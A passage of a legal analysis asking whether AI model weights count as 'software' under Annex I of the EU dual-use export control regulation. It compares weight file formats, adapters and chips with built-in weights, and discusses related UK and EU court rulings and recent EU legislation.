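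Software can depend on a file that is not itself a program. A video player, for example, has nothing to show without a film, and the film is usually much larger than the player. This weakens the answer supporters can give, that a thermostat setting only adjusts what the program already does, whereas inference code can do nothing useful without weights. Annex I also has no threshold at which a file becomes important enough to be a program. Under such a threshold, a network with twenty weights inside a thermostat might count as a setting and one with 70 billion as a program, although both are the same kind of file.

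A more workable test is whether the file itself specifies operations. A Python script specifies the operations that the interpreter performs. In ordinary inference code, the architecture determines each operation, and the weights are only quantities used in it. The AND neuron and the NOR neuron therefore go through identical steps, and the names "AND" and "NOR" describe their results. A diagram of NOR gates can also describe any logic circuit, and Annex I lists "diagrams" as an example of technical data.

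Some models make this test harder to apply. A mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks, called experts. For each piece of text, the inference code uses a small set of weights to score the experts and runs only those with the highest scores. The weights therefore help determine which operations the computer carries out, but so does any figure that affects a program's next step, such as the income threshold a payroll program uses to determine whether to deduct a tax.

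Tracr is the supporters' best example. Yet even its weights specify no operation until inference code reads them, and a training program could in principle produce exactly the same file. It would be strange to treat two identical files differently because of how someone made them. Supporters could use that point to argue that trained weights are programs, and opponents could use it to argue that compiled weights are not. Since companies do not make commercial models with Tracr, a court is unlikely to have to decide between these arguments.

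Opponents have another, weaker argument based on the word "sequence". Weights are stored in a particular order, but that order is not a series of steps. If someone swaps two neurons within a layer, along with all the weights that connect them to the layers on either side, the network still computes the same thing, whereas swapping two lines of a program usually breaks it. But some code does not set out steps either. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, a user describes the records they want and the database system determines how to find them. It would be hard to deny that a file of SQL queries is software, so a court is unlikely to interpret "sequence" very strictly. However, a query is still a request to do something, unlike a single weight such as −0.3.

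### Robots and machine tools

Annex I's definition of "robot" is also evidence that a program need not look like written code. A robot must have user-accessible programmability, which can be provided by the "teach/playback method". A worker guides the arm through a task, the controller records its positions, and the robot repeats the movements. Since user-accessible programmability is the ability to insert or change "programs", the recording is presumably a program, even though nobody wrote code and it may consist mostly of numbers.

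This is perhaps the closest analogue in Annex I to training a model on examples. It is a good answer to the argument that weights cannot be a program because no programmer wrote them.

The definitions for machine tools also weaken the distinction between numbers and instructions, since they evidently treat the same input to a milling machine as both. "Numerical control" is automatic control that uses "numeric data", while "contouring control" involves numerically controlled motions that follow "instructions that specify the next required position" and the speed of movement towards it.

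Supporters can fairly conclude that a list of numbers may be a sequence of instructions, but they still have to show that weights are such a list. The positions in a robot's recording are in order, and each one means "go here next". A weight has no comparable meaning, because the inference code determines what the computer multiplies it by and what happens to the result.

### Converting weights into executable code

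The definition of "program" also covers instructions "convertible into" executable form, and the usual conversion is from source code to object code. Annex I defines "source code" as "a convenient expression of one or more processes" that a programming system can turn into "object code", the compiled form that equipment can execute.

Weights seem to fit this pattern. One could say that they express a process, namely the one the network carries out, and engineers do have compilers that take a neural network and produce code for a particular chip. For a neuron with the weights 0.8 and −0.5 and a bias of 0.1, such a tool might produce the following:

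1. Multiply x₁ by 0.8.
2. Multiply x₂ by −0.5.
3. Add the two results.
4. Add 0.1.
5. If the total is below zero, output 0. Otherwise, output the total.

This is undoubtedly a program, but the conversion added its commands to multiply, add and compare. The tool had to take them from the architecture, because the weights are only three numbers, which could just as well be temperatures or the coordinates of a point.

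The grammar of the definition makes this a serious problem for supporters. The definition applies "convertible" to "a sequence of instructions", so the instructions must exist before the conversion, which changes only their form. If a file counted as a program whenever a tool could build a program around it, a photograph would be a program, since it is easy to generate code that draws it.

Compilers always add instructions, so adding them cannot disqualify a file from being a program. A single line of source code that sorts a list of names may become hundreds of machine instructions. But that line already contains the command to sort, and the compiler only fills in how to do it, whereas none of the three numbers is a command to multiply.

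The definition of "source code" does not support the argument that weights are "software", even though "expression of one or more processes" sounds wider than "sequence of instructions". Annex I defines "software" by reference to "programs", not source code. The word "convenient" in the source code definition also suggests a form in which people can write or read a process, and hardly anyone can do either with a file of weights.

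The conversion argument is much stronger for file formats that store the architecture as well as the weights, because such files describe the operations and their order. The argument is also clearly right about executable code that a compiler has produced with the weights inside it. That code is a program, and nobody would remove the weights before classifying it.

### Weights as part of a "collection"

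Software is "a collection of one or more" programs, and most programs contain some data, such as the value of pi in a calculator or the pictures in a game. If a company supplies inference code and weights as one product, supporters of counting weights as software can argue that the weights belong to the collection in the same way.

Read literally, the definition does not cover weights, because it refers to a collection of programs, not of programs and data. This reading is grammatically correct but too strict in practice, since authorities would have to separate every constant from the program that uses it. Entry 7D004 supports a more sensible approach. It covers "source code" that incorporates "technology" for developing certain flight control systems, so a file can evidently contain technology and still be source code. A court would probably treat weights written into a program's code as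 part of that program, and it might treat a closely integrated package of program and weights the same way.

However, the "collection" argument makes the status of the weights depend on what comes with them, so it is least useful for the most important transfers, those of weights alone. Suppose the Lyon company sends its customer in Toronto the inference code on Monday and the weights on Tuesday. Tuesday's transfer contains no program. Often the customer needs only the weights, because anyone can download inference code for many kinds of model free of charge.

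Supporters may object that exporters could escape the controls by sending the weights and code separately. Splitting conventional software would not avoid the controls, because each part of the program would still contain instructions. Weights, however, contained no instructions even before they were separated from the code. An authority could still treat two transfers under one contract as a single export of a collection, which seems a fair response to deliberate avoidance, but this does not help when the exporter never supplied the code.

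### The purpose of the controls

Under General Note 2 to Annex I, exporters should not defeat the controls by exporting uncontrolled goods that contain a controlled component, if that component is the goods' "principal element" and a buyer could realistically take it out or put it to another use. The factors that determine whether a component is the principal element include quantity, value and technological know-how. By these measures, weights would easily be the principal element of most AI products.

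General Note 2 is about goods, and it applies only when the component is already a controlled item. It prevents an exporter from avoiding controls by placing that component inside an unlisted item. The note cannot add items to the control list, so it does not help to decide whether weights are software.

The remaining, more general argument is that a court should read the undefined word "instructions" broadly to serve the Regulation's purpose. A court that did so would have to explain why the drafters wrote separate entries for libraries, codes and process recipes if "software" already covered data that determines how equipment performs.

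A broad reading of "program" could also turn calibration tables and settings files into software in all ten categories, with little warning to their exporters. A narrow reading would not necessarily free weights from control, since they might still be technology. The regulation's purpose is therefore a reason to look for some control over dangerous weights, but a weak reason to classify them as a "program".

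### The microprogram test

If weights are not a program, they could in theory still be a 'microprogram', with its elementary instructions, "special storage" and instruction register.

The best candidate is a set of weights in a chip built for AI. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, which the company described in detail in 2017, stored its weights in a separate Weight Memory and had an instruction for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). When the chip carried out that instruction, it multiplied incoming numbers by weights it had loaded from that memory. One could therefore say that the weights were in a "special storage" and that an instruction started a calculation with them.

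Even in this case, the weights do not fit the definition. A microprogram's storage holds elementary instructions, whereas the Weight Memory held numbers. The matrix instruction started a multiplication that used the weights, rather than execution of the weights themselves. The weights of most models fit even less well, because they are in ordinary memory alongside other data and no instruction in the register represents them.

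The microprogram category is also evidence about the scope of "software" as a whole. The drafters extended the definition below the level of ordinary programs to cover smaller instructions, but not the numbers that instructions use.

Annex I mentions neural weights in connection with hardware. Entry 4A004 covers 'neural computers', which a technical note describes as devices whose hardware can "modulate the weights" of the connections between their components based on earlier data. The drafters did not call these weights a program. This is only slight evidence that weights are not a program, because the entry concerns an unusual kind of machine and the drafters had no reason to classify a separate file of weights.

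### The premise in dispute

The disagreement is almost entirely about the third premise, specifically what counts as an instruction. If anything that determines what a machine does is an instruction, weights are instructions. If an instruction has to specify an operation, weights sent alone are not instructions, because the operations come from the architecture and the inference code.

The second test is the better reading of Annex I. It gives "instructions" its usual meaning in computing, is consistent with the separate treatment of libraries and keys, and covers a robot's recorded movements. A court might hesitate to hold that the most valuable part of an AI product is not software, and the text does not rule out classifying weights as software. But anyone arguing for that classification would need a test that includes a language model's weights and excludes a film, and the definition does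 not contain one.

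## How the answer changes with the file format and the package

Developers can save the same weights in several file formats, only some of which also specify operations. Under the narrow reading, an instruction has to specify an operation, so whether a model is "software" can depend on the format. The format makes almost no difference under the broad reading, which treats anything that determines a machine's behaviour as an instruction.

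### Safetensors files

Safetensors, a common format for releasing weights, is the easiest to classify. It comes from Hugging Face, a company that runs a large website for sharing AI models. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors* documentation, a file has three parts:

- The first 8 bytes give the length of the header.
- The header is a piece of text with the name, number type, shape and position of each array of numbers.
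- The rest of the file consists of the numbers, packed without gaps.

Nothing in the file specifies an operation. The header describes the numbers much as column headings describe a table, so under the narrow reading the file contains no program. The *Safetensors* page from PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks, likewise describes the format as having "no executable content". This is a security claim that opening the file cannot run malicious code. It does not settle the legal point, because the definition of "program" also covers instructions that a computer cannot yet execute.

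An engineer can often work out much of a model's architecture from the names and shapes in the header and then write the missing inference code, but this does not make the file a program. The header can also hold free text. A script pasted there would be a program, but the weights would still be numbers.

### Pickle checkpoints

Many PyTorch checkpoints (saved copies of a model) use pickle, Python's built-in method for saving objects. Python's *"Executable documentation" for the pickle module* describes a pickle as "a program for a virtual pickle machine". The virtual machine is software that behaves like a very simple processor. It rebuilds the saved object by carrying out each instruction in the file once, in order.

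A pickle file fits the Annex I definition almost word for word. It contains a sequence of instructions for carrying out a process, and a computer executes them through an interpreter, as it does with a Python script. The definition does not require loops, conditions or arithmetic, though an exporter could object that the pickle machine has none of these. One pickle instruction can also make Python call a function named in the file, which is why Hugging Face warns that pickle "runs arbitrary code".

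However, these instructions only rebuild the object. They do not run the neural network, and in most modern checkpoints they do not contain the weights. Since 2020, PyTorch has by default saved a checkpoint as a zip archive containing a small pickle and separate files of raw numbers. Under the narrow reading, the pickle is a program and the files of numbers are data stored next to it.

What the program does also matters, because control entries often describe software by its function. In the European Commission's 2025 edition of Annex I, entry 2D352 covers software for certain DNA synthesisers that is "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements" from digital sequence data. The instructions in a pickle can rebuild arrays of numbers, but they cannot design anything. A pickle checkpoint may therefore contain software that does not perform the function an entry describes.

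### ONNX files

ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is an open standard for moving models between programming tools. An ONNX file normally contains the architecture as well as the weights. The ONNX specification describes a graph of nodes that "contains all the executable elements". Each node calls an operator, such as matrix multiplication, and identifies its inputs.

The weights are in a separate part of the graph, the initializers. Microsoft's *Graphs and IR* documentation describes these as constants that the graph treats as inputs supplied in advance. The nodes are a "sequence" in a sense that the weights are not, because each node must come after any nodes whose results it uses, whereas the order of the initializers is unspecified.

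An ONNX graph is very probably a program even under the narrow reading, and weights stored in the same file would probably count as its constants. An exporter might say that the graph is only a diagram of a calculation, since the ONNX standard leaves open how the graph is run. Software may interpret it or translate it into executable code, and a manufacturer may even build it as hardware. But the definition of "program" includes instructions "convertible into" executable form, and a node that calls for a matrix multiplication is an instruction before anyone converts it.

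ONNX files use a storage method limited to two gigabytes, enough for about a billion weights at two bytes each. As mmapped.blog's *Transposing tensor files* explains, a developer with a bigger model has to put the numbers in another file and refer to it from the ONNX file. A model with 500 million weights can therefore be a single file that is a program, but one with 70 billion has to be a program plus at least one file of numbers.

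### Executables with embedded weights

A developer can also put the weights and the inference code into a single executable. Mozilla's llamafile, released in 2023, does this for language models, so a user can download and run one file. The whole file, including the weights, is plainly a program, even if the weights form a separate block that takes up nearly all of the space.

The neuron from earlier, with weights of 0.8 and −0.5 and a bias of 0.1, shows how much the format can matter. Suppose a developer stores each number in eight bytes. The header of a safetensors file could be this:

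`{"neuron":{"dtype":"F64","shape":[3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}`

It means that an array called "neuron" has three 64-bit numbers, which take up the first 24 bytes of the data. The file is 92 bytes long, with 8 bytes that store the header's length, 60 for the header and 24 for the numbers.

Saved as a group of three numbers in version 3 of the pickle format, the same values take up 33 bytes. Python's *pickletools* documentation shows how to list the instructions in such a file, and here there are seven:

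1. Use version 3 of the format.
2. Put 0.8 on the stack (a temporary pile of values).
3. Put −0.5 on the stack.
4. Put 0.1 on the stack.
5. Combine the top three values into one group.
6. Remember the group as item 0.
7. Stop.

None of these steps multiplies an input by a weight. An executable would contain the instructions to do that, add up the results and apply the cut-off at zero.

Under the broad reading, all three files are software. Under the narrow reading, the safetensors file contains no program, the pickle file is a program for rebuilding three numbers, and the executable is a program for calculating the neuron's output. Yet anyone who already has suitable inference code can get the same output from each file.

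### Should the law depend on the format?

The obvious objection to the narrow reading is that export control is concerned with what a recipient can do, which a change of format may not affect. Converting a pickle checkpoint to safetensors is routine and need not change any weights. Hugging Face designed safetensors to replace pickle for security reasons, so a developer who switched to protect users from malicious code would also unintentionally remove the only instructions in the file.

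A definition based on instructions has to separate files that contain instructions from files that do not, and Annex I already makes distinctions of this kind. Its definition of "robot" excludes arms whose movements depend on fixed pins or cams, even if an electronically programmed arm could make the same movements. The General Software Note exempts from control the minimum "object code" needed to operate or repair an item with an export licence, but not the source code of the same program.

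These examples only partly answer the objection. The owner of an electronically programmed arm can easily change its movements, while the owner of a cam-driven one cannot, and source code is much easier to modify than object code. Converting pickle to safetensors gives the recipient no comparable new ability. The objection is therefore convincing for pickle and safetensors, and an authority could address it by asking what the instructions in a file do. If they only unpack numbers, they should not affect how the authority classifies the weights.

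The objection is weaker for a safetensors file and an executable, because their contents differ. Only the executable includes the network's operations. This difference matters little in practice when the missing code is free to download, but that problem comes from the words "sequence of instructions" rather than from any file format.

### Adapters

An adapter is a small file that changes how an existing model behaves. In a common method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, the developer leaves the original weights alone and trains two much smaller grids of numbers. Leaving out a scaling factor, the calculation is

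W′ = W + BA

where W is a grid of original weights, B and A are the two small grids, and W′ is the result. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain only 65,536 numbers, or 1/256 as many.

An adapter saved as safetensors is not a program under the narrow reading, because the instruction to multiply B by A and add the result to W comes from the inference code. The adapter's dependence on another model doesn't affect this. A plug-in for a photo editor is useless without the editor, but it is software because it contains its own instructions.

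Under the broad reading, an adapter is software because it changes what the computer does. For the neuron above, an adapter could be a single number, such as 0.2, added to the second weight. Being an add-on would not exclude an adapter from control entries, since 3D225, the entry on software for frequency changers, covers add-ons to separate equipment.

The definition does not give an adapter the same status as the model it modifies, so an authority would have to classify the adapter separately. If the developer merges the adapter into the original weights and saves the result, the new file is an ordinary set of weights.

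### Chips with built-in weights

A manufacturer can also build weights into a chip's circuits, so that the chip can run only one model. By contrast, a memory chip that stores a weights file for another processor to read is only a medium, like a USB stick, and the file keeps its own classification.

A chip that performs the model's calculations is most naturally classed as goods, which Annex I puts in subcategory A. The definition of "digital computer" slightly supports this. Under its note, changing a stored sequence of instructions can include replacing a fixed storage device, but not "a physical change in wiring or interconnections". If the weights are part of the wiring, changing them would be a change to the hardware.

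The 2025 list has an entry, 3A001.a.9, for "neural network integrated circuits", with no further definition and no minimum performance. It is uncertain whether this entry covers a chip with fixed weights, because it comes under the heading "General purpose integrated circuits". A chip that can run only one model is not obviously general purpose, although a language model on such a chip might have thousands of uses.

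Under another rule, chips in this entry that are "unalterably programmed or designed for a specific function for another equipment" have the same control status as that equipment. A chip made with a fixed speech model for a hearing aid, for instance, would have the same status as the hearing aid. The note treats the chip as equipment and does not refer the exporter to the software entries, though a supporter of the broad reading could point out that "unalterably programmed" describes something permanent in a chip as programming.

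Anyone classifying such a chip now needs the 2026 list. According to AEB, the integrated circuits added to the list are in entry 3A501. The Brussels Times reports that the additions include some advanced computing chips with one or more digital processing units.

Weights built into a chip could therefore be easier to control than weights sent as a file. Under the narrow reading, the file is not software, but a hardware entry might cover the chip.

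### Classifying the whole shipment

The file format would matter less if an authority classified everything the exporter supplies as a single product. A typical model release is a folder with several weights files, a small file of settings such as the number of layers, and a file for converting text into numbers. It may also include Python code, often because the standard inference programs do not yet support the architecture. Only the code would clearly be software if the authority classified each file separately, but if it classified the folder as a whole, it could treat the weights as part of a software package.

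Annex I has no general rule on this, but several of its notes deal with particular combinations:

- Entry 2D002 covers software that lets electronic devices control certain machine tools, "even when residing in an electronic device or system". The software can therefore be controlled separately from the device that contains it.
- A note to the same entry exempts software "exported with" items outside Category 2, if it is the minimum they need to operate. Here the rest of the shipment does affect the result.
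- The note on information security requires exporters to check encryption and similar functions separately, even when they are part of another item.

The drafters evidently knew both approaches and chose between them case by case, so it is hard to infer a general whole-shipment rule from the list. The word "collection" in the definition of software might still support one.

Category 4 has a test for the "principal element" of a system, which is an element worth more than 35% of the system's total value. This test would be awkward to apply to weights because it values an element at the price the system's manufacturer or integrator paid for it, and a company that trains its own model does not buy the weights.

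The whole-shipment approach works best for a large ONNX model. The graph refers to the weights file, the developer had to separate the two because of a size limit, and neither is much use to the customer without the other. It would make sense to treat them as one program even if they arrived on different days. The approach cannot sensibly extend to inference code that the customer gets from somebody else, because the classification would then depend on what the customer already has.

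It could also include too much. A film sent with a video player would become part of a software package, although the same film sent alone would not be software. An authority could avoid this by combining only files that the exporter supplies as parts of one working program, but it would still have to decide how closely connected the files need to be.

| What the exporter sends | Contents | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
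|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors file | Header and numbers | Not software | Software |
| Pickle checkpoint | Instructions for rebuilding objects, and numbers | Contains a program, but only for unpacking | Software |
| ONNX file with weights inside | Operations and numbers | Very probably software | Software |
| ONNX file with separate weights | Operations in one file, numbers in another | Graph very probably software; weights only if classified together with it | Software |
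| Single executable | Inference code and numbers | Software | Software |
| Adapter saved as safetensors | Numbers that modify another model | Not software | Software |
| Folder of weights and inference code | Numbers and a separate program | Code is software; weights only if classified together with it | Software |
| Chip with weights in its circuits | Hardware that runs one model | Goods | Probably still goods |

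## How courts and other laws treat neural networks, programs and stored data

No known judgment applies the Annex I definition of "software" to model weights, but courts have answered similar questions in disputes over patents, copyright and agents' compensation. In the closest decision, the UK Supreme Court held in February 2026 that a neural network is a computer program. The ruling gives some support to the view that weights are software, but less than it first seems to, because the judges were considering a whole network and were free to define "program" themselves.

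### A neural network as a program in UK patent law

Emotional Perception AI, a start-up, applied for a UK patent on a system that recommends music and other media files. People's descriptions of two songs can show that the songs have a similar emotional effect. The company trained a neural network to find that similarity from measurable properties such as tone, speed and loudness, so the system can recommend a song with a similar effect from a quite different genre.

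The European Patent Convention, a treaty outside EU law, excludes "programs for computers" from patent protection "as such", and UK law has an equivalent rule. The company seeking the patent therefore wanted to show that a neural network is not a program, as an exporter of weights might also want to do. The patent office's hearing officer rejected the application in 2022. The High Court overturned that decision in 2023, holding that a network is not a program, but the Court of Appeal restored the refusal in 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit regarding the patentability of AI*.

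Emotional Perception AI argued that a program is a sequence of logical instructions that command a central processor. A network built as dedicated hardware has no such processor or sequence. A network emulated on an ordinary computer works in the same way, so in the company's view it could not be a program either. The Comptroller, who heads the patent office, replied that the weights and biases are the program, because they instruct the machine to perform a particular task. NIPC Law's *Emotional Perception AI Ltd v Comptroller in the Supreme Court* (2026) sets out both arguments.

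The Court of Appeal accepted the Comptroller's view. Lord Justice Birss defined a computer as a machine that processes information and a program as "a set of instructions for a computer to do something". He reasoned that the weights and biases, taken as a whole, are instructions for how the machine processes the information it receives, so they are a program whether the network is hardware or software. The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Examining patent applications involving artificial neural networks* (2024) summarises this reasoning, which is the strongest judicial support for the broad reading of "instructions".

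The UK Supreme Court also found that there was a program, but described it differently. It considered the Court of Appeal's definition of a computer too wide, since an oven, a smoke detector and an old-fashioned jukebox all process information. It also refused to limit computers to conventional digital ones. According to the official press summary of *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), a program is a set of instructions that a computer of any kind can follow to produce "desired manipulations of data". The court held that a neural network, an abstract model that engineers can implement on various kinds of hardware, is such a set of instructions.

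The UK Intellectual Property Office's July 2026 notice to examiners, *Search and Examination of UK Patent Applications under the Patents Act 1977* (2026), includes in those instructions the weights and biases, the topology (the number of layers and neurons and how they connect) and the mathematical function that each neuron applies. These features "operate in combination" to instruct the machine. The notice also rejects the common objection that a program must consist of "if X then Y" steps, because computers can process information in parallel. Under the notice, instructions that a computer generates through training count as much as those a person writes, and it does not matter whether anyone can still change the weights.

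### From the whole network to the weights alone

The two appeal rulings lead to different results for a file that contains only weights. The neuron described earlier has weights of 0.8 and −0.5 and a bias of 0.1. On the Court of Appeal's reasoning, those three numbers are a program. On the Supreme Court's reasoning, the program also includes the two inputs, the multiplications and additions, and the cut-off at zero. An ONNX file or an executable would contain all of this, but an ordinary safetensors file has only the numbers and some labels.

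A supporter of coverage can argue that a weights file is a set of instructions even without the rest of the network, because the patent office lists weights among a network's instructions. The words "in combination" weaken this argument, since they suggest that the features instruct the machine only together. A headnote in IPPT's *UK Supreme Court, 11 February 2026* (2026) likewise describes the network "as a whole" as the program. The judgment therefore fits the narrow reading fairly well, because a whole network specifies operations.

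A commentary from Nanyang Technological University (2025) had already drawn this distinction in October 2025. It criticised the Court of Appeal and argued that neural networks are not machines, and that weights and biases are not computer programs "in themselves". The Supreme Court later agreed that a network is not a machine. It did not need to decide whether weights are a program in themselves, because the patent application covered a complete system.

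The wording of Annex I is a bigger obstacle to using the case. The company lost on whether a network is a program partly because the Supreme Court rejected its definition of a program as a sequence of logical instructions. The patent treaty does not define the term, so the judges could choose a wider definition. Annex I does define it, and its definition begins with "a sequence of instructions", much like the company's. The Annex I definition does not require a central processor, so the company's argument would not apply in full. But an EU court could not replace "sequence" with "set" merely because the British judges preferred the wider word.

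The judges also read "program" widely because they thought it unreasonable to tie a patent treaty to the technology that is common today, and they mentioned quantum computers as an example of what might come next. This reason is weaker in export control, where courts have less need to stretch existing terms because the control list is updated often. The patent treaty dates from 1973 and is very hard to amend, while the Commission replaces Annex I about once a year, and quantum computers got their own entry in 2025.

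The company won its appeal even though the network was classed as a program, because under the approach the Supreme Court adopted from the European Patent Office, a claim avoids the exclusion if it involves any hardware, even an ordinary computer. The judges sent the application back to be assessed against the other requirements, and the hearing officer refused it on 1 October 2026 for lack of an inventive step. World IP Review's *UKIPO's veto of Emotional Perception patent is 'not good for the economy'* (2026) reports that counsel for the company called this "archaic thinking". The refusal does not affect the ruling on programs.

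In export control, the same label can create a duty to get a licence, backed by penalties, so a court should be more careful about where the category ends. The Court of Appeal had even less reason to be precise, because Lord Justice Birss thought weights would in any case be a mathematical method, which patent law also excludes. In Annex I, by contrast, software and technology have different entries and exemptions, so the choice of label can change the result.

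*Emotional Perception* may matter more in the United Kingdom than in the EU. The British control list contains the same definition of "software", and the EU Regulation still applies in Northern Ireland. A British judge deciding whether weights are software for export purposes would look at the case. An EU court could consider its reasoning but would have no duty to follow it.

### Values that a program keeps in memory

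The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has not ruled on neural networks, but it has considered numbers that change what a program does. Its 2024 decision in *Sony v Datel* concerned *MotorStorm: Arctic Edge*, a racing game for Sony's PlayStation Portable. Datel sold software that let players cheat, for example by using the turbo boost without the normal limits. The software ran alongside the game and, without rewriting it, changed values that the game had put in the console's working memory, such as the amount of boost remaining.

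Sony argued that Datel had altered its program without permission. A Hamburg court agreed, but the higher court there overturned that judgment in 2021. It found that Datel had changed data in memory but not the game's commands, according to TorrentFreak's *Sony vs Datel Game Cheat Copyright Questions Referred to EU's Top Court* (2023). Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the CJEU whether the EU directive on computer programs protects such data.

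The CJEU held that the directive protects the forms in which a programmer expresses a program, especially its source code and object code. It does not protect the content of variables that a running program places in memory and uses, provided that this content does not enable anyone to reproduce the program or create it later. TorrentFreak's *Sony Loses as CJEU Rules Datel's RAM Data 'Cheat' Non-Copyright Infringing* quotes this part of the ruling. The German court dismissed Sony's appeal in July 2025.

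*Sony v Datel* supports the argument that model weights are not a program. It shows that EU law can treat a program and the values it uses as different things, even when the values have a large effect on what the user sees. Weights are similar to those values in that inference code loads them into memory and uses them as it runs.

But unlike trained weights, the values in the game were produced by the game during play and depended partly on what the player did. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advised the CJEU on the case, stressed that such values do not yet exist when the programmer creates the program. Trained weights exist before anyone runs the model. Their developer supplies them, and inference code normally leaves them unchanged, so they are more like the map of the racetrack than the amount of boost remaining.

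The exception for content that enables someone to reproduce the program refers to the program that put the values in memory. For weights, this is the inference code, which the weights do not contain. That makes it harder to argue that the exception covers weights because a person needs them to reproduce a model.

*Sony v Datel* determines what a programmer can stop others from changing, so its finding that the directive does not protect these values is only indirect evidence of what a program is. Copyright can also leave unprotected things that are clearly related to a program. In *SAS Institute* (2012), the CJEU had held that copyright in a program does not protect its functionality, its programming language or the format of its data files.

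### Whether weights contain copies of works

Two judgments from November 2025 considered what a weights file physically contains, and they seem to conflict. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs after ChatGPT produced large parts of them in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular training texts and only reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole.

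The Munich Regional Court held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that their parameters contained copies. EU copyright law covers reproduction "by any means and in any form", which the court considered wide enough to include lyrics stored only as numerical values spread through the model and readable only by using it. The judgment was at first instance and open to appeal.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a photo agency sued the developer of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. The model had been trained outside the United Kingdom, so Getty argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported by letting people in the UK download it. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" under the relevant statute could be intangible, but rejected the claim because the weights did not store Getty's photographs and had never done so. Getty obtained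 permission to appeal on this point in December 2025, so a lawyer relying on the judgment would have to check the status of the appeal.

The two results conflict less than they first appear to. The Munich court inferred that the model contained particular lyrics because its outputs closely matched them. The London case proceeded on the basis that the weights did not store the photographs. One model can memorise a popular song and learn only general patterns from most of its other training data. There is still a legal disagreement about how directly a file must represent a work to count as a copy, but neither judgment shows that all weights contain copies or that none do.

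For Annex I, the Munich ruling is mainly relevant to fixation. If song lyrics can be fixed in parameters that nobody can read, it is harder to make the already weak argument that the parameters themselves are not fixed in a "medium of expression". *Getty* is relevant because the weights crossed a border by download, and the judge did not think their intangible form prevented them from being an imported article.

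Neither court had to decide whether weights are instructions. A program can contain a copy of a work, as a karaoke application contains song lyrics, so the copyright dispute could end either way without resolving the export question. The Munich judgment may still make weights sound more like stored data, since a file from which a computer recovers lyrics resembles a compressed text or music file.

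### Downloads as copies and as goods

EU case law is much clearer on whether software has to arrive on a disk. *UsedSoft v Oracle* (2012) concerned database software that most of Oracle's customers downloaded from its website. They paid once for a licence with no time limit. UsedSoft bought unwanted licences and resold them, and its customers then downloaded the software from Oracle. The court had to decide whether Oracle could control the resale of a copy after the first sale, given that no physical copy had changed hands.

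The CJEU held that it could not, because supplying a download with a permanent licence for a fee was a sale. The first buyer could therefore resell the copy after making their own unusable. The court treated online transmission as functionally equivalent to supplying a physical medium. This is consistent with the earlier conclusion that a downloaded program can still be "software" under Annex I.

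The later case *Tom Kabinet* (2019) shows why *UsedSoft* cannot make weights into software. A Dutch company that ran a market for second-hand e-books wanted the *UsedSoft* rule about downloads to apply to them. The CJEU refused because the EU legislature had intended equal treatment for physical and digital copies of computer programs, but not of e-books. A court must therefore decide whether a file is a computer program before it can apply the rule.

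*Tom Kabinet* also suggests a possible approach to packages of weights and code. The CJEU thought that if an e-book included a computer program, the program would be incidental and the text would be the essential part, so the special rules for programs would still not apply to the e-book. By the same reasoning, including a small amount of inference code in a model release might not turn a much more valuable set of weights into software. The comparison is limited because Annex I defines software as a "collection" of programs and copyright law has no similar phrase, but it is still a reason not to assume that everything in a package takes the status of its code.

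In *The Software Incubator* (2021), the issue was whether software could count as "goods". An agent had promoted a company's software for deploying and updating applications in data centres. When the company ended the contract, the agent claimed compensation under an EU directive that protects agents who negotiate the "sale of goods". The company, whose customers downloaded the software, argued that goods must be tangible.

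The CJEU found for the agent on this point. It defined goods as products that have a monetary value and can be the subject of commercial transactions, and held that software with a permanent licence qualified. The court again saw no reason to distinguish between software supplied on a disk and software supplied by download.

One could say the same of model weights, which have a monetary value. But such a wide definition is of little use for Annex I, which gives "software" its own subcategory and definition. A database, a film and a set of weights might all be goods for an agent's claim without being programs. An authority could cite the case against an exporter who argues that intangible things cannot be traded products, but few exporters are likely to argue this because the Dual-Use Regulation expressly covers electronic transmission.

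### Weights and software in recent EU legislation

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, mentions weights. Under Article 53, providers of some freely licensed general-purpose models do not have to prepare certain documents if they publish the model's "parameters, including the weights", and information about its architecture and use. The Act also defines training data as data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters". The legislature therefore had a precise term for a model's numerical values and treated them separately from the description of the architecture.

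The recitals are less precise about whether weights are software. Recital 102 refers to "software and data, including models" that developers release under open licences, so a model could be software, data or a mixture of both. Recital 115 recommends protecting powerful models by securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets". This lists weights separately from both algorithms and data sets, so it does little to settle whether they are software or data. According to recital 97, a model is an essential component of an AI system but not a system on its own, because it needs further parts such as a user interface.

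The Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, sets security requirements for digital products. It defines software as the part of an electronic information system "which consists of computer code". Unlike the Annex I definition, it does not require software to be fixed in a tangible medium. The wording seems to favour the narrow reading, since programmers do not usually call a list of learned numbers code. But the Act does not define "computer code", and its drafters had no need to consider weights separately from the product they belong to.

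The Cyber Resilience Act also covers components that companies place on the market separately. A regulator deciding whether a separately sold weights file is such a component would face much the same problem as an export authority. It would have to find computer code in the file or explain why numbers used by code are enough. Its decision would be useful evidence of how officials understand weights, though it would concern security rather than exports.

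The new Product Liability Directive, by contrast, expressly includes software in its definition of "product". It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It does not define software, but recital 13 gives operating systems, firmware, computer programs, applications and AI systems as examples. The directive covers software whether it is on a device or runs in the cloud.

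The directive's example of AI systems as software does not settle whether weights alone are software, because an AI system also includes the code needed to run it. The same recital excludes information from the definition of a product, including the content of media files and "the mere source code of software", whereas Annex I treats source code as software. The two laws use the word for different purposes, so applying one law's meaning to the other would produce obvious mistakes.

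The directive's treatment of digital manufacturing files is closer to the problem of weights. These files contain the information that a machine such as a 3D printer needs to make an object automatically. The definition of "product" lists them separately from software, although they affect what a machine does. Annex I similarly has separate entries for libraries and codes. The directive's separate listing suggests that EU legislators do not always think the word "software" covers a file that controls a machine, though they may have added the files simply to prevent argument.

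### What the silence of Annex I means

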